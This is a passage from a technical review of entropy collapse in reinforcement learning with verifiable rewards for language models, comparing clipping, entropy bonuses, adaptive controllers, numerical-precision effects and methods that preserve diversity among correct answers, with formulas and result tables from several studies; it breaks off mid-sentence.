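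Hao and colleagues compared estimated and actual entropy changes in three models. The correlation was between zero and 0.05 for the batch estimate and about 0.4 for their formula, which uses the entropy at each position and accounts for clipping. Their formula still assumes separate logits, which may be one reason the correlation is not higher. The criticism applies to how Clip-Cov and KL-Cov choose tokens. It does not apply to the covariance formula for a single position.

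Some methods encourage exploration by giving larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions. According to the same analysis, larger advantages amplify decreases in entropy as well as increases. In two such methods, entropy collapsed faster than under plain GRPO once it had started to fall.

### The two sides of clipping

GRPO often makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far these updates move the policy from the one that produced the batch. The upper bound on the probability ratio, 1 + ε_high, applies to tokens with positive advantages, and the lower bound, 1 − ε_low, applies to tokens with negative advantages.

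A rare token reaches the upper bound after a tiny absolute change in probability, so the bound mostly blocks the reinforcement of rare successes. Hao and colleagues confirmed this by counting clipped tokens in the first ten steps of GRPO. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, loosens the upper bound by raising ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets more of these entropy-raising updates through. Loosening the lower bound lowers entropy, because the policy can then suppress rare tokens further. When Hao and colleagues varied the two bounds, entropy moved as expected in both cases.

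*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping can lower entropy even when the reward contains no information. The paper analyses random rewards that make positive and negative advantages equally likely. Without clipping, their effects on entropy cancel on average, so any systematic change must come from clipping. Clipping at the upper bound lowers entropy and clipping at the lower bound raises it, provided the policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models do. In experiments with random rewards, entropy fell in models from several families. Some reported entropy collapse may therefore come from the training algorithm rather than the task.

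Clipping also slows the fall. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on entropy after training on one batch, equal to (1 − ε_low) times its previous value. With ε_low at 0.2, a batch can remove at most 20% of the entropy. Ten batches at that limit would leave 11%, so entropy can still collapse.

### Entropy flow without clipping

Entropy can collapse without clipping, which suggests that clipping is not the main cause. Clipping never applies in strictly on-policy training, which makes only one update per batch, because the policy being updated is the one that produced the rollouts and the probability ratio is therefore 1. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared this with GRPO making eight updates per batch, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.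 In both runs, entropy began at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

Xu and colleagues describe this as an imbalance in "entropy flow". At every update, some tokens raise entropy and others lower it. During the first 50 steps, the total decrease was much larger than the total increase, and the net change approached zero only as entropy bottomed out.

Their method, OPEFO, estimates the total upward push U and the total downward push D in each batch. It multiplies the updates from entropy-raising tokens by 1 + λ and those from entropy-lowering tokens by 1 − λ, with

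λ = (D − U) / (D + U).

If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. Each token's update keeps its direction, but the sum is no longer the gradient of expected reward, because rare successes and confident errors now get more weight. OPEFO also has no target level and is designed to keep entropy where it is, so it cannot restore entropy that a policy has already lost.

Petrenko and colleagues found a larger benefit from on-policy training. Qwen-3 models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO lost considerably less. RLOO is an on-policy method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. Petrenko and colleagues expect on-policy training to reduce entropy more when the model is already well calibrated to the task. This may explain the steep fall in Xu and colleagues' run, which trained a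 specialized mathematics model on mathematics.

### When every rollout earns the same reward

GRPO stalls when a policy's answers keep earning the same reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) studies how too much supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, can lead to this state. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, and trained each with GRPO for 400 steps.

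Before GRPO, pass@1 rose with longer fine-tuning, from 15.1% at the shallowest checkpoint to 18.7% at the deepest, while entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. But after GRPO, the shallowest checkpoint did better, with a peak pass@10 of 80.6% compared with 48.1% for the deepest, averaged over three random seeds.

Aphale and Liu explain the reversal as a feedback loop. A low-entropy policy produces near-identical answers, which earn identical rewards and leave no gradient to steer the policy towards correct answers. They suggest that the optimizer's leftover momentum and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, erode the policy's ability further.

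For rewards of 0 or 1, the expected variance within a group of g answers is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g,

where p is the probability that an answer is correct. The probability that all g answers earn the same reward is p^g + (1 − p)^g. With eight answers, more than half of all groups are uniform when p is below 8.3%. In one seed, the deepest checkpoint's pass@1 fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, about 85% of groups contain only wrong answers. The same thing happens harmlessly above 91.7%, where most groups contain only correct ones.

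In that seed, pass@10 fell from 52.7% at step 50 to 17.6% at step 200, then recovered to 33.1% by step 400. Some groups still contained a correct answer, so some training signal remained.

Entropy does not appear in the variance formula either. A high-entropy policy gets no signal if all its answers are wrong, while a low-entropy policy gets plenty if it is right half the time. The deepest checkpoint of Aphale and Liu's second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, had an entropy of 0.185 nats, below the 0.227 of the shallowest Qwen checkpoint. But its pass@1 started at 41%, about five times the 8.3% threshold, and it did not collapse under GRPO. The Qwen checkpoints' performance also did not follow entropy perfectly. In one seed, the checkpoint after 3.8 passes had more entropy than those after 1.9 and 2.9 passes but did worse than both.

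### A floor applied too late

Aphale and Liu tried to rescue the collapsed Qwen checkpoint with a KL penalty and with label smoothing, which makes the model less confident by spreading some of the target probability over other tokens. Neither worked. It is unsurprising that the KL penalty failed if its reference was the collapsed checkpoint itself, because the penalty would then preserve only the variety that was left.

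They did not test an entropy floor, but the mathematics suggests that a late one would act weakly. Although the marginal value of an option under an entropy bonus grows as the option becomes rarer, the push on its logit is

π(a) × (−log π(a) − H),

which shrinks towards zero. In the four-answer policy with one answer at 97% and three at 1%, the push on each rare answer is 0.044. If the rare answers have fallen to one in a million each, it is 0.000014, about 3,200 times weaker. The squared charge in Yang and colleagues' floor hardly helps. With the floor at 0.693 nats, the shortfall between these two policies grows only from 0.525 to 0.693. Optimizers that enlarge small gradients may speed up the recovery, and so may a controller that keeps raising the weight.

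An entropy floor added late in training also raises the probability of right and wrong answers by the same amount if they are equally rare. The reward can separate them only after the policy samples a correct one. With eight rollouts per question, an answer with a probability of one in a million appears in about one of every 125,000 groups. Entropy could therefore return to its target well before accuracy recovers.

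In Cui and colleagues' runs, almost three-quarters of the fall in entropy came in the first twelfth of training. An entropy floor has to be active during that period to prevent this loss. If it was not, the developer may do better to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

### Numerical precision

Some of the evidence for entropy collapse may come from a software problem. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16, a 16-bit number format, before computing the ratio used for clipping. BF16 has few significant digits, so near −4.6, the log-probability of a token with 1% probability, neighbouring values are 0.031 apart.

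The rounding errors are roughly symmetric in the logarithm of the ratio, so they bias the ratio itself slightly upward. For example, exaggerated errors of +0.1 and −0.1 multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. The average bias from BF16 is much smaller, but Petrenko and colleagues measured its effect on clipping and found that more tokens hit the upper bound and fewer hit the lower one than in full precision. Rounding therefore acts like a tighter upper bound and a looser lower bound, both of which reduce entropy.

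They corrected the rounding and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits, which reduces the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. They then ran DAPO with Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by using simulated apps. Entropy rose rapidly instead of collapsing as it had before the changes.

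Petrenko and colleagues conclude that some previously reported collapses may have been artefacts of numerical precision. This weakens earlier evidence about how fast and how far entropy falls under clipped training. Aphale and Liu, for example, fine-tuned their models in BF16, and rounding may have added to the fall they saw during GRPO. It also complicates comparisons between methods, because an entropy bonus that appears to prevent collapse may be compensating for a rounding error. Rounded ratios cannot explain the collapse in Xu and colleagues' on-policy run, where clipping had no effect, although a mismatch between the two kinds of software still could. They also cannot explain the low entropy that Aphale and Liu measured before GRPO began.

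### Controllers that work in both directions

In some of Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, DAPO's entropy rose uncontrollably. They therefore designed two methods that push entropy back towards its initial level from either side. ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping bound, raising ε_high by 5% when entropy is too low and lowering it by 5% when entropy is too high, within a range of 0.20 to 0.32. REPO changes the advantage itself:

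A_REPO = A − β × (log π + H).

A positive β lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of rare ones. One version, REPO-D, sets β to counteract the predicted fall in entropy. Petrenko and colleagues prove that REPO-D is equivalent to an entropy bonus that uses only the sampled tokens, which saves memory. A simpler version, REPO-R, makes β proportional to the size of the advantage, so it reinforces rare successes more and penalizes rare errors less. The strength of this adjustment doubles when entropy is below its initial level and halves when entropy is above it.

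Holding entropy constant can slow learning and reinforce wrong answers. In the three-answer example with the first answer correct, the natural-gradient formula requires a β of 0.74 to bring the covariance to zero. The adjusted advantages are +0.11, −0.37 and +0.43, so the update reinforces the third answer, which is wrong, almost four times as strongly as the correct one. Accuracy still improves because the second answer loses so much probability, but at only 29% of the original rate. REPO-R makes a much smaller adjustment in practice, since Petrenko and colleagues cap its strength at 0.05.

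They also tested whether preserving entropy helps a model learn a second task. They trained Qwen-3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and repeated this in reverse order, with three seeds each. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, while those trained with REPO-R, which adds entropy control to GRPO, continued to learn. This is some evidence that an entropy term can preserve a policy's ability to learn, as well as the spread of its outputs.

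## Controlled training runs with answers that can be checked

An ablation compares training runs that differ in one setting, so any difference in outcome is evidence of that setting's effect. The ablations below change how training controls entropy but keep the reward the same. A verifier scores the answers, so a decline is unlikely to come from a reward that favours wrong answers.

### Skywork-OR1 and the choice of weight

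*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The team started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long solutions of its R1 model, and trained them further on mathematics and code.

In an early comparison, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.005 kept entropy higher than one with a weight of 0.001 and led to better test scores. In a later series by He and colleagues, however, the 0.005 weight made the model collapse. They tried five fixed weights on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that had completed its first stage of training, with two updates per batch of rollouts. At 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner at the larger weights. None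 of the five weights kept entropy stable, though a workable value may lie between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

The effect of a given weight also depends on the data. In two runs with identical settings, including a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. A weight tuned on one dataset may therefore not work on the next.

He et al. therefore replaced the fixed weight with a controller that has a target entropy of 0.2 nats. The weight starts at zero, grows by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target, and shrinks by 0.005 after each step with entropy above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. A fixed weight of 0.005 wrecked the model when it was applied throughout training, so the controller probably does better because it turns the bonus off once entropy has recovered.

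He and colleagues tested the controller with four updates per batch, a setting in which entropy had collapsed quickly without it. With the controller, entropy did not collapse and test scores were higher, but entropy still fluctuated widely. They suspect that the entropy bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary, and they recommend the controller only for one or two updates per batch. They used it in all stages of training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Entropy generally stayed above 0.2 and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily, but that run had no comparison run without the controller.

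### Reusing each batch of rollouts

With one update per batch, the same kind of model needed no entropy term. In one run, He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 2,700 steps with neither a bonus nor a KL penalty, using 64 questions per batch and 16 answers to each. Entropy declined gradually. The model reached 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The released Skywork-OR1-7B, which they trained with the controller, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6% on the same benchmarks. The released model also trained in stages with increasing length limits, so the comparison does not isolate the controller's effect, but it makes a large benefit from the controller unlikely in on-policy training.

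In runs with two or four updates per batch, entropy dropped to very small values within a few steps and test scores stopped improving consistently. It made no difference whether the extra updates came from splitting the batch into smaller pieces or from going through it several times. On-policy runs with only 16 or 32 questions per batch did not collapse, so small batches alone were not the cause. Larger batches did not prevent collapse either. With four updates per batch, entropy collapsed at least as fast with 256 questions as with 64.

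Extra updates per batch are tempting because they add almost no time. Generating the answers takes most of the computation, so 1,000 steps took 116 hours with one update and 118 hours with four. In these runs, the entropy term mainly offset damage from learning on outdated rollouts, but only partly. Even with the controller or looser clipping, entropy fell faster than in the on-policy run.

On-policy training does not always protect entropy, as Xu and colleagues' run showed. The starting model may explain why He and colleagues got a different result, since theirs already wrote long chains of reasoning.

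Looser clipping also helped only within a narrow range. In the run with four updates per batch, raising the upper bound ε_high from 0.20 to 0.25 or 0.265 slowed the fall in entropy and improved test scores. At 0.28, the value that DAPO recommends, entropy rose sharply and scores did not improve.

### Four settings on a broader mix of tasks

In *Scaling Up RL*, a team at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They compared four settings: no entropy control, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001, DAPO's looser clipping, and an adaptive entropy bonus modelled on the Skywork controller.

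Without entropy control, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The other three settings reduced the collapse to varying degrees. The NVIDIA team found the adaptive bonus the most flexible but disliked having to calibrate its target. For the main training, they combined the KL penalty with an upper clipping bound of 0.4. The comparison reports no benchmark scores for the four settings, so it shows their effect on entropy but not on accuracy.

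In another test, setting the lower clipping bound ε_low at 0.1 instead of 0.2 gave the policy more entropy but worse results. The tighter bound also slowed the drop in probability of bad tokens, so the extra entropy came partly from mistakes that the policy had not yet unlearned.

The NVIDIA team's success with a KL penalty conflicts with the findings of He and colleagues, whose penalty, with a weight of 0.001, pulled the policy back towards the original model during the second stage of training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 then improved little. The NVIDIA team used a penalty ten times weaker and periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. Replacing the reference lets the policy keep learning, but the penalty then no longer protects any variety the policy has lost since the previous replacement.

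These controls did not prevent every abrupt failure. When the NVIDIA team extended their first run, validation scores on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, dropped sharply even though the KL penalty and the looser clipping were both active. The team recovered by resetting the reference policy and the optimizer. He et al. report a similar failure when training a 32-billion-parameter model on another team's mathematics data. After 300 steps, accuracy fell steeply, eventually to its level before training. The problem did not occur with their own data mixture.

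The written accounts do not show whether entropy was still healthy before either drop, so neither drop can be clearly attributed to a failure of entropy control. The NVIDIA team do not discuss whether entropy fell before the Codeforces scores did, and He and colleagues do not make clear whether their controller was on.

### One weight and two datasets

In *Magistral*, the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) list the entropy bonus among the methods they tried and dropped. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and then on mathematics and code, with the same bonus weight. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only mathematics, but exploded on the mixed data.

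Looser clipping maintained entropy on mathematics, where the bonus had been too weak, and let it decrease on the mixed data, where the bonus had been too strong. Rastogi and colleagues therefore relied on clipping in their full-scale training. For Magistral Medium, they adjusted ε_high by hand between 0.26 and 0.28 to keep entropy stable. They used 0.3 for Magistral Small, which started with far lower entropy after being trained to imitate the larger model's solutions.

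Clipping has a structural advantage over a bonus in that it only changes how far a reward-driven update can go. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the clipping bounds have no effect, but a bonus still pushes entropy up. However, the hand adjustments and the sharp rise in entropy at 0.28 in the Skywork runs suggest that the right bound also varies from task to task. Rastogi and colleagues report neither the weight of the bonus nor test scores for this comparison, so it is evidence of instability but doesn't measure any loss of accuracy.

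### How a strong bonus produces noise

In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a fixed entropy bonus. Entropy exploded at step 40 with a weight of 0.005, but did not explode with a weight of 0.001. They then compared the model whose entropy had exploded with the original on questions from AIME 2024.

In the original model, a few sensible tokens shared nearly all the probability for the first word of the answer. In the exploded model, the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked among the most likely. In the rest of the answer, only a small fraction of positions originally had high entropy, typically at words such as "To", "Once" or "Then" that set the direction of the next step. After the explosion, nearly every position had high entropy and the output was mostly meaningless.

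Jiang and colleagues attribute this to two causes. The first is the size of the vocabulary, a problem predicted by the theory of large action spaces. The second is that one odd token makes the text after it harder to predict, which raises entropy at later positions too.

The explosion must have come from the path that training took rather than from the optimum of the objective, because the objective scores pure noise below the starting model. Entropy over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is at most 11.9 nats, so noise would receive a bonus of at most 0.005 × 11.9 = 0.06. Before training, the model was already right on about 21% of attempts across five benchmarks. If it did about as well on the training questions, its expected reward was roughly 0.2.

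Entropy may explode partly because the bonus acts even where the reward gives no signal. As more answers become incoherent, more groups contain only wrong answers, and the reward does less to counteract the bonus. He and colleagues removed groups with uniform rewards from each batch partly for this reason. Entropy still exploded with four of their five fixed bonus weights, so uniform groups are not the whole explanation.

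Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative, SIREN, that makes the entropy term more selective. At each position, it calculates entropy only over the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Within each answer, it counts only the positions where this entropy is highest. It then penalizes the squared difference between the resulting average and its value at the start of training. Unlike a floor, this penalty also applies when the average rises above its starting value.

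On five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 44.2% without an entropy term, 44.5% with the plain bonus and 46.1% with SIREN. With majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, the averages were 48.7%, 49.2% and 54.6%. About four-fifths of SIREN's majority-voting lead over training without an entropy term comes from the two AIME contests, where it got seven more questions right out of 60. The result is encouraging for selective entropy terms, but it depends largely on a few questions.

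The table collects the fixed weights from four studies, including the earlier one by Cui and colleagues.

| Study | Little effect, or entropy kept falling | Entropy steadier | Entropy climbed or exploded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 0.0001, 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| He and colleagues, five-weight series | 0.0001 | none | 0.0005 to 0.01 |
| Jiang and colleagues | not tested | 0.001 | 0.005 |
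| *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* | not tested | 0.001 | 0.002 |

No entropy weight worked in all four studies. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady for Cui and colleagues but made it explode in two other studies.

### Similar accuracy at very different entropies

The last study in the table, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, makes the broadest comparison of methods. Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 256 questions per batch, 16 answers per question and no KL penalty.

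One set of runs varied only the weight of a fixed entropy bonus. Without the bonus, entropy collapsed. A weight of 0.001 eased the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training. A weight of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made the collapse worse.

Jin and colleagues also tested the Skywork controller, with its target set to the model's entropy before training, 0.366 nats. Entropy first fell sharply, then rose and fluctuated around the target. The initial fall is expected because the controller's weight starts at zero and grows only after entropy has dropped. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and overtook the run without control, which had levelled off early. A model can therefore become more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy, so the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted to uncontrolled runs does not describe a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy.

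The next table compares some of their methods. Accuracy is the average over 64 answers per question, and the mathematics columns average five benchmarks. Every trained model except the one in the second row was updated four times per batch. The reweighting method multiplies the updates from tokens with positive advantages by a factor between 0 and 1. It lowers the factor when entropy is below 0.2 and raises it when entropy is above 0.2.

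| Training method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 | LiveCodeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | – | 20.4% | 68.3% | 3.6% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.0% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.7% | 6.3% |
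| Looser upper clipping (0.28) | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
| Only positive advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 10.9% |
| Only negative advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 3.6% |

Average math accuracy hardly depended on final entropy. Across the full comparison, final entropy varied by a factor of 60, but accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Four methods ended close to 0.2 nats, and their accuracies spanned most of that range, so accuracy evidently depends more on how a method controls entropy, or on chance variation between runs, than on the final level.

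Pass@64 in mathematics followed entropy more closely. Every run in the comparison that ended with entropy below 0.02 nats had a pass@64 of 71.3% or less, and every run that ended above 0.1 nats had 72.0% or more. Preventing collapse seems to have preserved some rare correct solutions without much improving the typical answer. But the differences are small, and on a 30-question contest, one question changes pass@64 by 3.3 points.

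Making more updates per batch had a similar drawback. It increased the reward on the training problems, but going from one update to four raised average test accuracy in mathematics by less than one point and lowered pass@64 by about three.

Higher entropy was associated with lower coding accuracy (rank correlation −0.89). All these models trained only on mathematics, and the collapsed GRPO run scored about twice as high on LiveCodeBench as the run with the adaptive bonus at 0.366. Part of the gap may arise because the team sampled test answers at the model's full probabilities, and one bad token can break a program. Sampling more conservatively might narrow the gap.

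No method prevented a loss of range in instruction following, which was outside the training domain. Keeping token entropy up during mathematics training did not prevent it either. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a required format, average accuracy rose from 22.7% to between 28% and 34%. But pass@64, the share of prompts on which at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, fell from 80.5% before training to 72.9% at best, in the plain GRPO run with one update per batch. It fell to 69–70% with the adaptive bonus and to 66% with the reweighting method.

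Jin and colleagues repeated much of their Qwen analysis with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy on IF-Eval was +0.63 for Qwen and −0.83 for Llama. The Llama coefficients appear to rest on only about six models, so they are too uncertain to show that the relationship reverses in Llama. They still support the team's conclusion that entropy is a poor general proxy for performance.

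### Varied wording and confidence

Entropy correlated much more strongly with the variety of the text than with its correctness. To measure variety, Jin and colleagues divided the number of distinct sequences by the total number for each length from one to five words or tokens, then multiplied the five fractions. On answers to AIME 2024 questions, the rank correlation between this measure and entropy averaged 0.88 over the four runs with different bonus weights, and it was 0.89 for Llama.

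Variety followed entropy both in the run where the bonus pushed entropy up and in the runs where entropy fell, so a shared decline during training does not fully explain the correlation. A more serious limitation is that the measure of variety counts only wording. Even gibberish raises it, because random tokens rarely repeat a sequence, so the correlation does not show that the model uses more methods or reaches more answers.

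In the same study, Jin and colleagues link entropy collapse to poorer calibration. For each model, they compared the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect answers. Before training, the average was clearly higher for correct answers. GRPO raised it for both kinds of answer and narrowed the gap. A negative weight on the entropy term strengthened both effects, while weights of 0.001 and 0.002 progressively weakened them. GRPO also narrowed the gap in Llama.

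This measures calibration only indirectly. A full test would check whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Since training more than doubled the Qwen model's accuracy, some increase in confidence was justified. The narrower gap is stronger evidence of harm, because it makes the model's probabilities less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A positive entropy term reduced this harm even though the reward was sound, a benefit that accuracy scores alone would not show.

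Prompt entropy was less informative. Jin and colleagues compared how predictable each question's text was to the model with how often the model answered the question correctly. The average correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.21 for Llama, so low entropy on a question is not a useful sign that the model can solve it.

### Prevention, delay and runs that stop too early

An ablation shows prevention only if the uncontrolled run collapses and the controlled run continues well past that point with stable entropy. The adaptive bonus comes closest to meeting this standard. In the experiments by Skywork and by Jin and colleagues, entropy collapsed without the bonus and stayed near or above a set level with it. The reweighting method achieved the same result without a bonus. Both methods adjust to entropy measured during the run, which a fixed weight cannot do.

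Other interventions only delayed the fall in entropy. The NVIDIA team sampled training answers at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities, and found that entropy started higher but still declined steadily. A bonus of 0.0001 in the Skywork series did not stop the decline either. Moderately looser clipping slowed it, and on-policy training made it gradual. Delaying the fall can still be enough if the run ends before low entropy does harm. The on-policy Skywork run, for example, improved for 2,700 steps while its entropy fell.

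For most fixed weights that seemed to work, the evidence doesn't show whether the entropy bonus prevented collapse or only delayed it. Entropy can take a long time to explode, as it did at the smaller weights in the Skywork series, and Jin and colleagues' run at 0.002 became unstable only in its later stages. A weight of 0.001 might also have failed if training had continued. These delayed explosions also limit the claim that entropy terms prevent sudden collapse, because a fixed bonus can prevent a collapse into near-identical answers but cause a sudden collapse into noise.

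Gradual loss of accuracy is harder to study with these experiments because a sound reward keeps correcting the policy, so accuracy on similar problems usually rises or levels off. The choice of checkpoint can also hide a decline. Jin and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the best score on AIME 2025 and used it for all the other benchmarks, so their scores would not show whether the model peaked early and then deteriorated.

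The evidence is also narrow. Most of the comparisons use one run per setting, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Apart from the Mistral experiment and a few replications on Llama, all the models are based on Qwen, and most of the training and test problems are mathematical. Jin and colleagues first tried the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but it often repeated itself endlessly during training, so they switched to the instruction-tuned version. Methods that work on Qwen may therefore depend on how well prepared that model already is.

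Results can also vary for reasons unrelated to entropy control. In another experiment, they trained the Qwen model on two selections of 616 problems, one random and one from a few clusters of similar problems. Final entropy was almost the same, at 0.029 and 0.024 nats, but average mathematics accuracy was 41.2% with the random selection and 45.1% with the clustered one. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst entropy-control methods in their main comparison.

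## Experiments that measure diversity and accuracy separately

In Jin, Gao and colleagues' comparison, average accuracy was barely related to final entropy. One reason is that total entropy adds up several kinds of uncertainty, and training can remove one kind without changing the others. In the softmax example, an extreme case, the same entropy went with an accuracy of either 71% or 9.6%. Several recent experiments avoid this problem by measuring or changing diversity only among correct answers.

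### Three parts of entropy

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of a policy's whole answers according to the verifier's verdict. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, then

H(answer) = h(p) + p × H(answer | correct) + (1 − p) × H(answer | wrong),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty over whether the answer will be right or wrong. The identity holds because drawing an answer is equivalent to drawing the verdict first and then an answer with that verdict, and the uncertainties of the two stages add up. The first part is largest at p = 50% and zero for both certain success and certain failure, so a fall in it is not a sign of progress by itself.

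Suppose a question has two correct answers and four wrong ones. Before training, the policy is right half the time and splits its probability evenly within each group. The table shows two possible results of training, with entropy in nats.

| | Before training | Variety kept | Variety lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% | 67% |
| Uncertainty over right or wrong | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Spread among correct answers, times p | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0 |
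| Spread among wrong answers, times 1 − p | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Total entropy | 1.73 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Effective number of correct answers | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the middle column, entropy falls by 37% only because accuracy rises, and the policy still gives the two correct answers equally often. In the last column, entropy falls by the same amount, but the policy no longer gives one of the correct answers and is less accurate. These two outcomes can't be distinguished by logging total entropy alone.

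In the models that Yu and colleagues trained, average token entropy was also higher in failed answers than in successful ones, for all six training methods at both model sizes. Because failed answers might come from harder questions, the researchers repeated the comparison within questions that had at least eight failed and eight successful answers. Entropy was still higher in the failed answers in all 12 comparisons, and ten of the confidence intervals excluded equality. A policy can therefore meet much of an entropy floor through uncertainty in its failed answers.

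### Why training narrows the set of correct answers

A verifier's reward leaves open how a policy divides its probability among correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, argue that random sampling then settles the matter. In GRPO, every correct rollout in a group has the same advantage A, so an answer that appears more often gets a larger total push. With K rollouts and a step size of η, the log of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities changes on average by

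η × A × K × (π₁ − π₂).

The larger the leading answer's lead, the faster it grows. When an answer's probability is well below 1/K, most groups of K samples don't include it, so training can't reinforce it from those groups.

Rewarding correctness does not inevitably cause this drift. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal update, which raises reward while staying close to the current policy, multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor. If two correct answers start at 20% and 2% and the factor is 3, they end at 60% and 6%, still in a ratio of ten to one. The drift comes from the ordinary policy gradient, which takes larger steps for likelier answers.

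In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) find the same proportional growth at the optimum of training with a KL penalty. They call it "reinforcement bias" and count it as a cause of lost diversity, but proportional growth alone leaves the shares among correct answers unchanged. Their other mechanism, selection bias, does change those shares, because training can reward a correct answer only after sampling it and is more likely to sample answers the base model already favours.

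Noise alone can reduce entropy. Huang and colleagues analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with the same reward. No answer becomes more likely on average, yet entropy still tends to fall. For example, if a random step changes the probabilities of two answers from 50/50 to either 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance, the average probabilities stay at 50%, but entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. The covariance formula misses this effect because it is accurate only to first order in the step size. The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the model's parameters along each update, which may not hold for a neural network.

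### An entropy bonus in a small test environment

Lochab and colleagues tested their account in a setting with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, where they could observe every probability exactly. They ran GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds each.

When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the first came to dominate in every seed. Entropy among the correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum, or 1.2 effective options out of three. With a starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, it ended at 32%, or 1.4 effective options. From an equal start, one output still came to dominate in every seed, but which one was arbitrary. The first dominated in three runs and each of the others in one. Total accuracy stayed high throughout, so an accuracy curve would not have shown the loss of diversity.

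An ordinary entropy bonus kept the three correct outputs balanced, but it also moved probability onto the 17 wrong ones, and more so at larger weights. This is what the softmax formula predicts. At the optimum, the wrong outputs together get

17 / (17 + 3 × exp(1/τ)),

which is 0.03% at τ = 0.1, 3.7% at τ = 0.2 and 43% at τ = 0.5. The bonus did prevent collapse among the correct outputs in this test, and wrong answers were the price.

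The same paper contains a theorem that, with a small enough bonus, the optimal policy gives wrong answers zero probability. This contradicts the softmax optimum, in which no probability is zero. The proof assumes that moving a small probability ε between answers changes entropy by at most a constant times ε. But when an answer's probability is near zero, the change is about ε log(1/ε), which is larger.

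### Rewarding variety only among correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the remedy that Lochab and colleagues propose, maximizes

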